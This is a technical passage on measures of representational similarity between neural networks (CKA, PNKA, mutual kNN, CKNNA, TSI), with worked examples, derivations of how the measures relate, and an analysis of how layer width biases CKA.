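A second network processes the same anchors and gives its own vector $r'_i$ for the same input. Both vectors have $m$ entries, even if the two layers differ in width, and entry $j$ of each is the input's similarity to anchor $j$. Rotation and uniform scaling leave the cosines unchanged, so one can compare $r_i$ with $r'_i$ directly. If every input serves as an anchor and inner products of centered vectors replace the cosines, then $r_i$ is a row of the centered kernel matrix, and the cosine between $r_i$ and $r'_i$ is the PNKA score.

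Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on FastText and Word2Vec, two English word embeddings trained on different data. They took about 20,000 words that appear in both, chose 300 random anchors, and scored each word in three ways. The first score was the cosine between the word's two anchor vectors. The second compared the word's ten nearest neighbours in each space, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct words in the two lists. The third was the word's rank when the vectors in the second space were ordered by closeness to its vector in the first space.

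| Score, averaged over words | Original vectors | Anchor vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Shared neighbours (of all distinct ones) | 0.00 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Rank of the word itself (1 = always first) | 0.00 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

The ranges cover both directions of search. A value of 0.34 to 0.39 for shared neighbours corresponds to between five and six shared words out of ten. So a word can nearly always be matched to itself across the two embeddings, but only about half of its closest neighbours are the same in both.

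The ranks are more convincing than the cosine of 0.86, because cosines between vectors with mostly positive entries can be high even when the vectors are unrelated. If the similarities to the anchors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, two unrelated anchor vectors have a cosine of about 0.96. Centering the original vectors guards against this, and Moschella and colleagues rely on many networks doing it internally. A high rank avoids this problem because the word has to score higher than 20,000 others.

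They also used the per-input cosine to compare about 2,000 networks with one accurate reference network, all trained to classify nodes in the Cora graph. The networks most similar to the reference tended to be the most accurate. As a network trained, its similarity and accuracy rose together, with an average correlation of 0.955 among networks that reached 50% accuracy. Similarity to one good network therefore seemed to be a label-free proxy for performance.

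That does not hold everywhere. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, applied the same score to networks that predict how physical and mathematical systems, such as a double pendulum, change over time. Across the seven systems, more accurate networks generally had higher similarity. But Transformers and echo-state networks (recurrent networks whose internal connections stay at their random starting values) forecast well despite low similarity to the others. A network can evidently be good at this task without arranging its inputs as other good networks do.

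Both studies averaged the per-input cosines before relating them to accuracy. Averaging is reasonable for ranking networks, but it loses the main advantage of a pointwise measure. The average cannot show whether the Transformers represent every state of the pendulum differently or only a few unusual ones.

### What one extreme vector can do

The other main argument for pointwise measures, which applies only to those that use neighbours or ranks, is that a single outlying input can dominate a structural measure such as CKA. In the four-animal example, CKA is high almost entirely because both networks represent the jellyfish as unlike the other animals. Entries that involve the jellyfish account for 1,118 of the 1,191 in CKA's numerator. Removing the jellyfish and re-centering the other three animals lowers CKA from 0.96 to 0.03.

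The jellyfish is not among the two nearest neighbours of any other animal, so removing it leaves all of their neighbour lists unchanged. PNKA lacks this protection, since the jellyfish accounted for a large share of the dog's score. A measure that scores inputs separately can therefore still be sensitive to extreme vectors.

Huh and colleagues had a related reason for turning to neighbours after CKA showed only a very weak trend. CKA also takes into account exactly how similar unrelated things are, and in their gallery of captioned pictures, about 99% of the pictures are outside any given picture's ten nearest neighbours. An earlier study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) had the same difficulty with CKA and instead used model stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another.

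Changing the measure after the first one gave a weak result invites suspicion. Huh and colleagues reported the switch openly, and they also built a measure that moves gradually from one to the other. Centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is CKA restricted to shared neighbours. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in both networks, and 0 otherwise. Then

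$$A(K,L) = \sum_{i \neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}} .$$

In $A(K,K)$ both networks are the first one, so $\alpha_{ij}$ marks all of the first network's own neighbours, and likewise for $A(L,L)$. When $k$ covers the whole gallery, every pair counts and the formula becomes CKA, apart from each input's similarity to itself. For the other extreme, replace every product of similarities by 1. The numerator is then the number of shared neighbours, which is $nk$ times mutual kNN, and each term in the denominator is $nk$. What remains is

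$$\frac{nk\cdot \mathrm{mKNN}}{\sqrt{nk\cdot nk}} = \mathrm{mKNN}.$$

Huh and colleagues computed CKNNA between vision models and language models for values of $k$ from the full 1,024 downwards. With large $k$, there was no clear trend as the language models improved. As $k$ shrank, a consistent upward trend emerged across the different kinds of vision model. The trend is therefore unlikely to depend on one favorable setting of mutual kNN. However, the researchers divided each curve by its own standard deviation, so their plot shows how steady the trend is but not how large it is.

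CKNNA still depends on the sizes of the similarities. In the animal example with $k = 2$, it is $89/170$, or 0.52, and 81 of the 89 come from a single entry, the jellyfish's similarity to the dog. The jellyfish is the most extreme input, and it still dominates the sum when the sum is restricted to neighbours, because it has neighbours too, even though they are distant.

When Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another, most of the measures they tried ranked the pairs of models similarly. Results between vision and language models varied more, both with the measure and with the task on which the vision model was trained. Gröger and colleagues later found a similar difference between measures. After they corrected for chance, CKA between vision and language models dropped substantially, while agreement on neighbours persisted.

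Each published value of mutual kNN is an average of per-input scores. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) defines these scores separately, but researchers mostly use the average. In October 2026, for example, Deng, Fang and colleagues used the average in *CHORD*, which is about detecting hallucinations, the fluent but false answers of language models. A detector trained on one model's internal activations usually fails on another model, and they wanted to find features that would carry over.

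Across five pairs of models and 5,000 examples, mutual kNN with $k = 10$ was 0.03 to 0.11 for the raw activations and 0.17 to 0.30 for features built from the relations between the words of an answer. A detector trained on one model's raw activations did no better than guessing on the other model in the pair. With the relational features, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one) rose to between 0.62 and 0.67.

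Deng and colleagues used neighbour agreement to help choose features, not as the detector itself. Agreement above chance also did not guarantee that the detector would transfer. Two random lists of ten would overlap by only 0.002, so even the raw activations, on which transfer failed, agreed at least 15 times as often as chance. One likely reason for the failure is that neighbour agreement is unaffected by rotations, whereas a detector depends on particular coordinates.

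### Counting which of two inputs is closer

Mutual kNN requires a choice of $k$ and ignores everything beyond it. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, proposed a measure without that setting, the Triplet Similarity Index (TSI). It takes an input $i$ as the anchor and asks which of two others, $j$ or $l$, is closer to it. The score is the share of all such questions that the two networks answer alike:

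$$\mathrm{TSI} = \Pr_{i,j,l}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(d^X_{ij}-d^X_{il}\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(d^Y_{ij}-d^Y_{il}\big)\Big],$$

where $d^X$ and $d^Y$ are the distances in the two networks, and $i$, $j$ and $l$ are different inputs chosen at random. A TSI of 0.8 means that the networks agree on 80% of triplets.

If the two representations are unrelated, the expected score is one half. For random inputs, $j$ is as likely as $l$ to be the closer one in each network, so the networks agree with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. If ties occur with probabilities $p_X$ and $p_Y$, the expected score changes slightly, to $p_Xp_Y + \tfrac12(1-p_X)(1-p_Y)$. The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the width of the layers, so a researcher can judge a TSI against the same baseline in every study. Soares and colleagues give the example of a score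 of 0.57 between images and text, which is only 14% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

TSI also limits how much a few inputs can matter. Suppose $u$ of the $n$ inputs keep their vectors in a network and someone moves the rest anywhere at all. A triplet made up entirely of unmoved inputs gives the same answer as before. The share of such triplets is

$$c = \frac{u(u-1)(u-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)},$$

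and the moved inputs can affect only the remaining $1-c$. The score therefore cannot change by more than $1-c$. With 20 moved inputs out of 1,000, $c$ is 0.94, so TSI changes by at most 0.06, however far the vectors go.

Soares and colleagues tested this by comparing a representation with a copy of itself in which they had moved 2% of the vectors in random directions. They used 1,000 artificial points and 10,000 image representations from a trained Transformer. As they moved the vectors further, TSI stayed close to its guaranteed minimum, while CKA, mutual kNN and CKNNA fell almost to zero. The results for mutual kNN and CKNNA seem to contradict the argument for comparing neighbours.

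This happens because they ranked neighbours by inner product, and an extremely long vector has a very large inner product with every input on its side of the origin. With 20 such vectors in random directions, about ten are on the same side as a typical input, enough to fill its list of ten neighbours. Ranking by ordinary distance avoids this, because a vector that moves far away drops out of the other inputs' lists. On average, 2% of the entries would then need replacing. Huh and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before comparing them, which also removes the problem, and they cut off the largest activation values because Transformers are known to produce extreme ones. The protection that neighbours offer therefore depends on how the vectors are scaled and ranked, which is easy to overlook.

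Using ranks also has drawbacks. In the animal example, the networks agree on 6 of 12 triplets, so TSI is 0.5, the value for unrelated representations, although the two differ only by a swap of cat and wolf. The networks disagree on all three of the jellyfish's triplets, yet its PNKA score is 0.99. Its squared distances to the other animals are all between 45 and 50, and TSI counts a reversal among them as much as a reversal between a close neighbour and a remote one.

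TSI also does not focus on close neighbourhoods, because in a gallery of 1,024, only about 2% of an anchor's comparisons involve any of its ten nearest neighbours. A clear baseline does not make a measure the best for every purpose. Shi and colleagues tried to predict when one can align two representations without knowing which inputs correspond, and a different score did better than either TSI or mutual kNN with $k = 10$.

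The bound on outliers makes TSI a poor way to find the inputs on which two networks differ. If two networks agree perfectly on 980 images and place the other 20 in unrelated positions, TSI is still at least 0.94. The average is as uninformative about those 20 images as CKA was about the 710. But TSI is an average of one score per anchor, the share of that anchor's comparisons on which the networks agree. Each of the 980 images keeps an anchor score of at least 0.96, while the scores of the other 20 can fall to around one half, so a list of anchor scores would reveal them.

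## Why the two kinds of measure often agree, and how they come apart

CKA, like TSI, combines scores for single inputs, and those scores are PNKA. CKA's numerator adds up $\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs. The part that comes from row $i$ is the numerator of $\mathrm{PNKA}(i)$, which equals $\mathrm{PNKA}(i)$ times the lengths of the two rows. Adding up the rows and dividing by CKA's denominator gives

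$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathrm{PNKA}(i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\|\tilde K_i\|\ \|\tilde L_i\|}{\|\tilde K\|_F\ \|\tilde L\|_F}.$$

The weight of input $i$ is the product of its two kernel-row lengths, divided by the product of the two matrix norms. CKA therefore includes the row lengths that PNKA leaves out.

### How the weights work

The weights never sum to more than 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths. Applied to the two networks' lists of row lengths, this gives

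$$\sum_i \|\tilde K_i\|\,\|\tilde L_i\| \ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_i \|\tilde K_i\|^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i \|\tilde L_i\|^2} \ =\ \|\tilde K\|_F\,\|\tilde L\|_F .$$

Dividing by the right-hand side gives $W = \sum_i w_i \le 1$. The sum $W$ is the cosine between the two networks' lists of row lengths, and it equals 1 only if the two lists are proportional.

The squared length of row $i$ is the sum of $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ over all inputs $j$, where the vectors are centered. An input therefore has a long row if it lies far from the mean, and also if many other inputs lie in the same or opposite direction. In the four-animal example, the jellyfish has a weight of 0.73 and the other three animals have a combined weight of 0.26, so CKA (0.96) is closer than the plain average (0.92) to the jellyfish's score (0.99).

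The number of similar inputs can affect an input's weight in CKA as much as its distance from the origin does. Suppose the inputs form tight groups in perpendicular directions, all equally far from the origin, and ignore centering. An input in a group of $m$ has $m$ equal nonzero entries in its row, so its row length grows as $\sqrt m$ in each network and its weight grows as $m$. The weight of the whole group grows as $m^2$. If each group is a class of photographs, a class ten times as large as another has a hundred times its weight in CKA, but only ten times its weight in average PNKA.

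The difference between CKA and the average PNKA score, $\bar p$, has an exact form:

$$\mathrm{CKA} - \bar p \;=\; \sum_i \Big(w_i - \frac{W}{n}\Big)\big(\mathrm{PNKA}(i) - \bar p\big)\; -\; (1-W)\,\bar p .$$

CKA is higher than the average pointwise score when inputs with large weights score higher than the rest, and lower when the row lengths are not proportional. If all the rows have the same length, the two measures are equal.

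Kolling and colleagues describe PNKA as a local decomposition of global measures, but they support this with experiments rather than algebra. For three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average PNKA and CKA never differed by more than 0.01. The formula makes this match less surprising. Both datasets have equal-sized classes, and a trained classifier tends to place its classes at similar distances from the mean, so the row lengths probably varied little. The two terms in the formula could also have cancelled, since low-scoring images near the mean would raise CKA while mismatched row lengths would lower it. The match may not hold for a gallery with uneven classes or a few extreme vectors.

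### Neighbour lists as a matrix

Mutual kNN has the same form. Let $A$ be an $n \times n$ table with $A_{ij} = 1$ if input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the first network, and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ be the same table for the second network. Each row contains $k$ ones, so $\|A\|_F = \|B\|_F = \sqrt{nk}$. The product $A_{ij}B_{ij}$ is 1 exactly when both networks list $j$ as a neighbour of $i$. Hence

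$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i |N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)| = \mathrm{mKNN}.$$

Every row has length $\sqrt k$, so every input has weight $1/n$. The cosine between the two versions of row $i$ is the share of neighbours that input $i$ keeps.

Deng and colleagues argue that mutual kNN is more than an ad hoc choice because it closely resembles CKNNA when $k$ is small. The matrix form links mutual kNN to CKA more directly, without relying on that resemblance, which was poor for the four animals.

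Treating neighbour lists as kernels can miscount shared neighbours. Kernel matrices are symmetric, so many CKA programs compute the numerator as the trace of a product, $\sum_{i,j} \tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ji}$. Neighbour tables are not symmetric. In network A, for example, the jellyfish's nearest neighbour is the cat, but the cat's is the wolf. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), which compares an agent's sensory features with its movements, puts a 0/1 neighbour table into a kernel alignment formula without making it symmetric. The trace then counts cases where $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ in one table and $i$ is a neighbour of $j$ in the other. For the four animals with $k = 1$, that sum is 1, whereas mutual kNN counts no shared neighbours.

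CKA, average PNKA and mutual kNN all combine cosines between matching rows, but they differ in the following ways.

| | Entries of the matrix | Centering | Weight of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | inner products | rows and columns | product of row lengths |
| Average PNKA | inner products | rows and columns | equal |
| Mutual kNN | 0 or 1 | none | equal |

The largest difference between the two kinds of measure comes from the entries of the kernel matrix. Gröger and colleagues note that a transformation that preserves the neighbour sets cannot affect mutual kNN but can alter every row of the kernel matrix.

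Centering usually matters less for mutual kNN. Two unrelated lists of $k$ neighbours share $k/(n-1)$ of their entries on average. If a researcher subtracts the mean from each row of $A$ and $B$, leaving out the diagonal, the average row cosine becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{mKNN} - k/(n-1)}{1 - k/(n-1)},$$

which is zero on average for unrelated networks. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 inputs, this lowers a score of 0.20 to 0.19. With four animals and $k = 2$, it lowers 0.875 to 0.625, because each list already contains two of the three possible neighbours.

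A larger $k$ brings more distant inputs into mutual kNN, but the score does not approach CKA because the entries remain 0 or 1. At $k = n-1$, every list contains all the other inputs, so the score is 1 for any two networks. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) is therefore only partly right in setting $k$ to 5 on the grounds that a larger value would turn mutual kNN into a global measure.

### When perfect scores for every input imply a perfect CKA

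If CKA is 1, the two kernel matrices are proportional and every PNKA score is 1. The converse is nearly true, and the proof shows when it fails.

Suppose $\mathrm{PNKA}(i) = 1$ for every input. The two rows of input $i$ then point in the same direction, so $\tilde L_i = c_i\tilde K_i$ for some positive number $c_i$. Both matrices are symmetric, so the similarity of $i$ and $j$ appears in row $i$ and again in row $j$:

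$$c_i\tilde K_{ij} = \tilde L_{ij} = \tilde L_{ji} = c_j\tilde K_{ij} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (c_i - c_j)\,\tilde K_{ij} = 0 .$$

Two inputs with nonzero similarity must therefore have the same constant. If chains of such pairs connect all the inputs, then all the constants are equal, so $\tilde L = c\tilde K$ and CKA is 1. The second representation is then the first one rotated (or reflected) and rescaled.

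The argument fails only if the inputs split into groups with zero similarity between them, because each group can then have its own constant. Such groups lie in perpendicular subspaces, and each group's mean must equal the mean of the whole set, because every row of a centered kernel matrix sums to zero. Real data will almost never meet these conditions exactly.

Scores slightly below 1 are a different matter. In that case $\tilde L_i = c_i\tilde K_i + r_i$, where the remainder $r_i$ is perpendicular to $\tilde K_i$, and the same steps give

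$$|c_i - c_j| \le \frac{|r_{ij}| + |r_{ji}|}{|\tilde K_{ij}|}.$$

A PNKA score of 0.99 leaves a remainder of about 14% of the row's length, since $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 0.14$. If two inputs have a small similarity, even a small remainder lets their constants differ greatly. A network can therefore stretch nearly perpendicular groups of inputs by different amounts while every PNKA score stays close to 1.

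### Three cases in which the scores disagree

The smallest example of the exception has four inputs. The first network maps them to $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The second network maps the first two inputs to the same points as before, but maps the other two to $3e_2$ and $-3e_2$.

The row for $e_1$ is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ in both networks. The row for $e_2$ is $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ in the first and $(0, 0, 9, -9)$ in the second, which has the same direction. Every PNKA score is 1, but

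$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{4\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 9}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{4 + 4\cdot 81}} = \frac{40}{51.2} = 0.78 .$$

The whole loss comes from the weights, which sum to 0.78 because the row lengths are not proportional. CKA reflects this change better than PNKA does. In the first network, $-e_1$ is the farthest input from $e_1$, at a distance of 2, and the other two are at $\sqrt2$. In the second, $-e_1$ is still at a distance of 2 but is now the nearest, because the other two have moved to $\sqrt{10}$. The PNKA score of $e_1$ remains perfect because its row has zeros for the other two inputs, and these stay zero however far those inputs move.

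An example with six inputs shows the opposite failure. Both networks place one pair at 10 and −10 along the same axis. They place the other four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, at 1 and −1 on two further axes, with one pair on each axis. In the first network $a$ is opposite $b$ and $c$ is opposite $d$, while in the second $a$ is opposite $c$ and $b$ is opposite $d$.

The row for $a$, restricted to these four inputs, is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ in the first network and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ in the second. Their cosine is one half, and the same is true of $b$, $c$ and $d$. The distant pair scores 1, so the average PNKA is $(2\cdot1 + 4\cdot\tfrac12)/6 = 0.67$. But the distant pair contributes $4\cdot100^2 = 40{,}000$ to CKA's numerator and the other four inputs contribute 4, so

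$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{40{,}004}{40{,}008} = 0.9999 .$$

Each member of the distant pair has a weight of almost one half, and each other input 0.00005. Without the distant pair, CKA would be 0.5. The pointwise scores are far more informative here, because they show that two thirds of the inputs have changed their relations to one another.

In both cases, CKA and PNKA compare the same entries and differ only in how they weight them. Soares and colleagues describe a change that neighbour lists do not detect. For example, one network might place nine inputs in three tight clusters of three, with centres at $(0, 0)$, $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A second network moves the third cluster to $(10, 1)$, so that it is beside the second cluster instead of the first. Every input's two nearest neighbours are still the other members of its own cluster, so mutual kNN with $k = 2$ is 1, as is CKNNA. However,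 CKA is 0.25, and average PNKA is lower, at 0.18, because the cluster that moved has a negative score.

| Case | Mutual kNN, $k=2$ | Average PNKA | Sum of weights | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four animals | 0.875 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Stretched pair | 0.75 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Distant pair | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Moved cluster | 1 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

(For the distant pair, the value of mutual kNN assumes that both networks break ties in the same way.)

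Average PNKA helps explain why mutual kNN and CKA disagree, because it uses the same similarity-matrix entries as CKA but weights inputs equally, as mutual kNN does. In the distant-pair example, average PNKA agrees with mutual kNN, so CKA must be high because of its weights. In the moved-cluster example, average PNKA is close to CKA, so the disagreement comes from the entries. There, average PNKA differs more from mutual kNN than from CKA, even though average PNKA and mutual kNN both score inputs separately. A gap between mutual kNN and CKA is therefore little evidence about whether scoring inputs separately caused it.

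Measures can also agree because of how networks solve a task. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and match up to a linear map in adjacent layers, their individual neurons must match too.

### Agreement at every $k$

Mutual kNN missed the moved cluster because it looked at only one neighbourhood size. With $k = 5$, each list would have included the nearest other cluster, and the score would have fallen. Soares and colleagues prove that perfect agreement at every size is the same thing as a perfect TSI. If no input has two others at exactly the same distance, then

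$$\mathrm{TSI} = 1 \iff \mathrm{mKNN} = 1 \ \text{ for every } k = 1, \dots, n-2 .$$

A TSI of 1 means that, for each input, the other inputs have the same order of closeness in both networks, so its first $k$ neighbours are the same for any $k$. Conversely, suppose each input has the same first $k$ neighbours in both networks for every $k$. Its $k$-th neighbour is the only one of the first $k$ that is not among the first $k-1$, so that neighbour is also the same in both networks. The whole order therefore agrees, and the TSI is 1.

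For imperfect scores, Soares and colleagues have only an inequality:

$$\mathrm{TSI} \ \le\ \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} k\cdot \mathrm{mKNN}_k .$$

The right-hand side is an average of the mutual kNN scores, weighted in proportion to $k$. A high TSI therefore requires high average agreement, mainly at large $k$. In a gallery of 1,024, the values of $k$ from 1 to 10 together receive about 0.01% of the weight, so the inequality allows a TSI close to 1 even if no input keeps any of its ten nearest neighbours.

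The bound is also loose for unrelated representations. Their $\mathrm{mKNN}_k$ averages $k/(n-1)$, and the right-hand side is about two thirds, while their TSI is one half. High neighbour overlap at large $k$ does not guarantee a high TSI.

### Which orderings fix the geometry

A ranking gives only the order of distances, but enough rankings can determine the distances almost completely. Since the 1960s, researchers had conjectured that a large set of points could be reconstructed from the order of the distances between them, apart from the set's position, orientation and scale. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved this in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*. Their theorem uses comparisons between any two pairs of points, such as whether $i$ is closer to $j$ than $k$ is to $l$.

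TSI uses fewer comparisons, since both distances must start from the same input. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) showed that these are enough. The theorem assumes that the points lie in a bounded, connected, open region of $d$-dimensional space and fill it ever more densely as their number grows. A map that sends the points into a bounded part of the same space and preserves all of these comparisons then approaches a combination of rotation or reflection, shift and uniform scaling, at least away from awkward parts of the region's boundary.

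The proof first takes the limit, in which the points fill the region and the map is continuous. Suppose $y$ and $z$ are equally far from $x$. If $z$ moves slightly away from $x$, it is farther from $x$ than $y$ is, so its image must be at least as far from the image of $x$ as the image of $y$ is. Letting the movement shrink to zero gives the same inequality for the original $z$. Exchanging $y$ and $z$ gives the reverse inequality, so the images of $y$ and $z$ are equally far from the image of $x$.

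The map therefore sends isosceles triangles to isosceles triangles and equilateral ones to equilateral ones. In the plane, if two equilateral triangles share a side, the midpoint between their outer corners is also the midpoint of that side. Arias-Castro uses this to show that the map preserves midpoints. In higher dimensions, regular simplexes such as the tetrahedron replace the triangles. A continuous map that preserves midpoints must send straight lines to straight lines, and if it also preserves isosceles triangles, it must scale all distances by the same factor.

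A four-point example shows why many points are needed. Soares and colleagues place four inputs on a line at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, with $D$ very large, and then move the last one to $D+1$. Each input's distances to the others keep the same order, so TSI is still 1, but the distance between the last two inputs has halved. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI), their version of TSI for comparisons between separate pairs, falls to one third.

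The number of inputs needed can be very large. When the map preserves all comparisons between pairs, Arias-Castro bounds the largest error by a constant times $\varepsilon_n$, the greatest distance from any place in the region to the nearest input. In $d$ dimensions, $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes at least $2^d$ times as many inputs, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. For comparisons from a shared input, Arias-Castro's bound shrinks only as $\sqrt{\varepsilon_n}$, and halving it in ten dimensions takes at least about a million times as many inputs. Both are upper bounds, so the true error may be smaller. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, found the best possible rate for points on a line and showed that some condition on how well the points fill the interval is necessary.

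The assumption that both sets of points lie in a space of the same dimension is just as important. Suppose one network places its inputs along a straight segment and another bends that segment into a semicircle. The straight-line distance between two points on a semicircle grows with the length of the arc between them, so distances are ordered the same way in both networks, however many inputs there are. TSI, QSI and mutual kNN (at every $k$) therefore give perfect scores, even though the shapes differ. Linear CKA is about 0.97 if the inputs are spread evenly along the curve. Two layers with hundreds of neurons have more than enough dimensions for such bending.

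Researchers often scale each vector to length 1, as Huh and colleagues did, which places the inputs on a sphere. A sphere is a surface rather than an open region of the surrounding space, so Arias-Castro's theorem doesn't cover it. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved the corresponding result for cosine similarity. They showed that as the number of inputs grows, comparisons from each input fix the inputs' positions on the sphere up to a rotation or reflection.

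They also studied a single input whose neighbours' positions are already known. Knowing which of two neighbours is closer to the input places it in one half of the sphere. Further comparisons narrow down its position, but with finitely many neighbours, a small region of possible positions always remains. Of these results, this is the closest to a pointwise measure, and it also shows a limit of such measures. An input's ranking can locate it relative to the other inputs, but can't be used to tell whether those inputs have moved.

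Mutual kNN at a single $k$ provides much less information than a complete ranking. Arias-Castro also considered comparisons restricted to each point's $K$ nearest neighbours, including comparisons among those neighbours, and could guarantee recovery only if $K$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n\log n}$. For 1,024 inputs that expression is about 84, whereas $k$ is usually 10, but the theorem concerns growth rates, so it doesn't set a threshold for a particular gallery. Terada and von Luxburg had argued earlier that unordered neighbour lists could be enough, but Arias-Castro considered their proof incomplete.

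### Why partial agreement is different

Real networks do not agree on every comparison. In Soares and colleagues' example, the TSI between images and text is 0.57, so 43% of comparisons disagree and neither theorem applies. The proof about neighbour lists identifies the $k$-th neighbour by comparing two complete lists, so it fails if even one list differs. Arias-Castro's proof assumes that the map preserves every comparison. To show that the map keeps isosceles triangles isosceles, it uses comparisons between almost equal distances, which are the first that a small disturbance reverses.

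A score can be very close to 1 even when detail is completely lost. Soares and colleagues shuffle the inputs within one of two distant clusters, which leaves mutual kNN at 1 when $k$ covers the rest of a cluster and lets CKA approach 1 as the clusters move apart. TSI falls below 1 by an amount that depends on the number of clusters. Suppose there are 100 distant clusters of ten inputs each, and the second network shuffles every cluster at random. A comparison can change only if both inputs being compared are in the same cluster, which is true of about 0.9% of comparisons. TSI therefore stays above 0.99, while agreement on the single nearest neighbour falls to about one in nine, the chance level within a cluster.

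Soares and colleagues argue that TSI reliably measures alignment even for moderate numbers of inputs, partly because orderings determine geometry in the limit. They show that the score settles quickly as inputs are added, but a stable score of 0.57 still indicates only partial agreement. The limit theorem would constrain the geometry only if the score were 1.

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* provides some theory for imperfect orderings. It studies comparisons that come from one true arrangement of points, each reversed independently with some probability. Independent errors tend to cancel over many comparisons, so this is a natural model for people's judgments of similarity. It is a poor model for two networks, because if one network places a single photograph differently, all the comparisons involving that photograph can change together, and collecting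 more of them will not average the difference away. The model also assumes a single true arrangement, but the researcher is trying to find out whether the two networks share one.

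## What moves a kernel alignment score besides shared structure

CKA can be 0.89 for two networks with nothing in common and below 0.1 for two that hold the same information. This happens because the formula is sensitive to factors that have little to do with what the networks share, such as layer width, the number of inputs and a few extreme vectors.

### Width

Suppose two networks each have $d$ neurons, and their responses to $n$ inputs are all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself, $K_{ii}$, is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$. Its similarity to another input is a sum of $d$ products that mostly cancel, so its size is about $\sqrt d$. Both kernel matrices therefore have large positive entries on the diagonal, even though the networks are unrelated, and their other entries match only by chance.

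In CKA's numerator, the diagonal contributes about $nd^2$ and everything else averages out to almost nothing. The denominator contains the squares of all the entries, which come to $nd^2$ for the diagonal and about $n^2d$ for the rest. Hence, with $r = d/n$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{d+n} = \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

CKA's chance baseline is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many neurons as inputs. Gröger and colleagues derive the numerator by counting neurons instead of inputs. The covariance between two unrelated neurons, estimated from $n$ inputs, has an average square of $1/(n-1)$. Each square is small, but CKA adds them up over all $d^2$ pairs of neurons.

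In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a formula for the baseline between layers of unequal width, which amounts to the geometric mean of the two networks' values of $d/(d+n+1)$. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. The formula gives a baseline of 0.07 for the narrowest and 0.71 for the widest, and the CKA they measured also rose with width.

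Real layers have a lower baseline than their width suggests, because their neurons are correlated. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a representation's principal directions, repeating the calculation replaces $d$ with the participation ratio,

$$p = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. A layer of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 50 has a baseline of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, not 0.8. Nobody should therefore subtract $r/(1+r)$ from a published score without looking at the variances.

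Width also inflates the score when two networks share some structure. Gröger and colleagues consider vectors that mix a common random signal with private noise, whose CKA is $\rho^2$ for an unlimited number of inputs. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers widen, whatever $\rho$ is. Between these two limits, the diagonal argument gives a CKA of approximately $(\rho^2 + r)/(1 + r)$.

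| Neurons per input, $r$ | CKA, unrelated networks | CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

At $r = 8$, the difference in score between no relationship and a moderate one shrinks to 0.03. Gröger and colleagues report values of $r$ from 0.19 to 8 for the vision and language models in the dispute over convergence, so wider models could easily look more alike just because they are wider.

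PNKA scores each input separately, but it has the same problem because each row of the kernel matrix includes the input's similarity to itself. In row $i$, this diagonal entry contributes $d^2$ to the numerator, and the squared length of the row is about $d^2 + nd$, so two unrelated networks again score about $d/(d+n)$.

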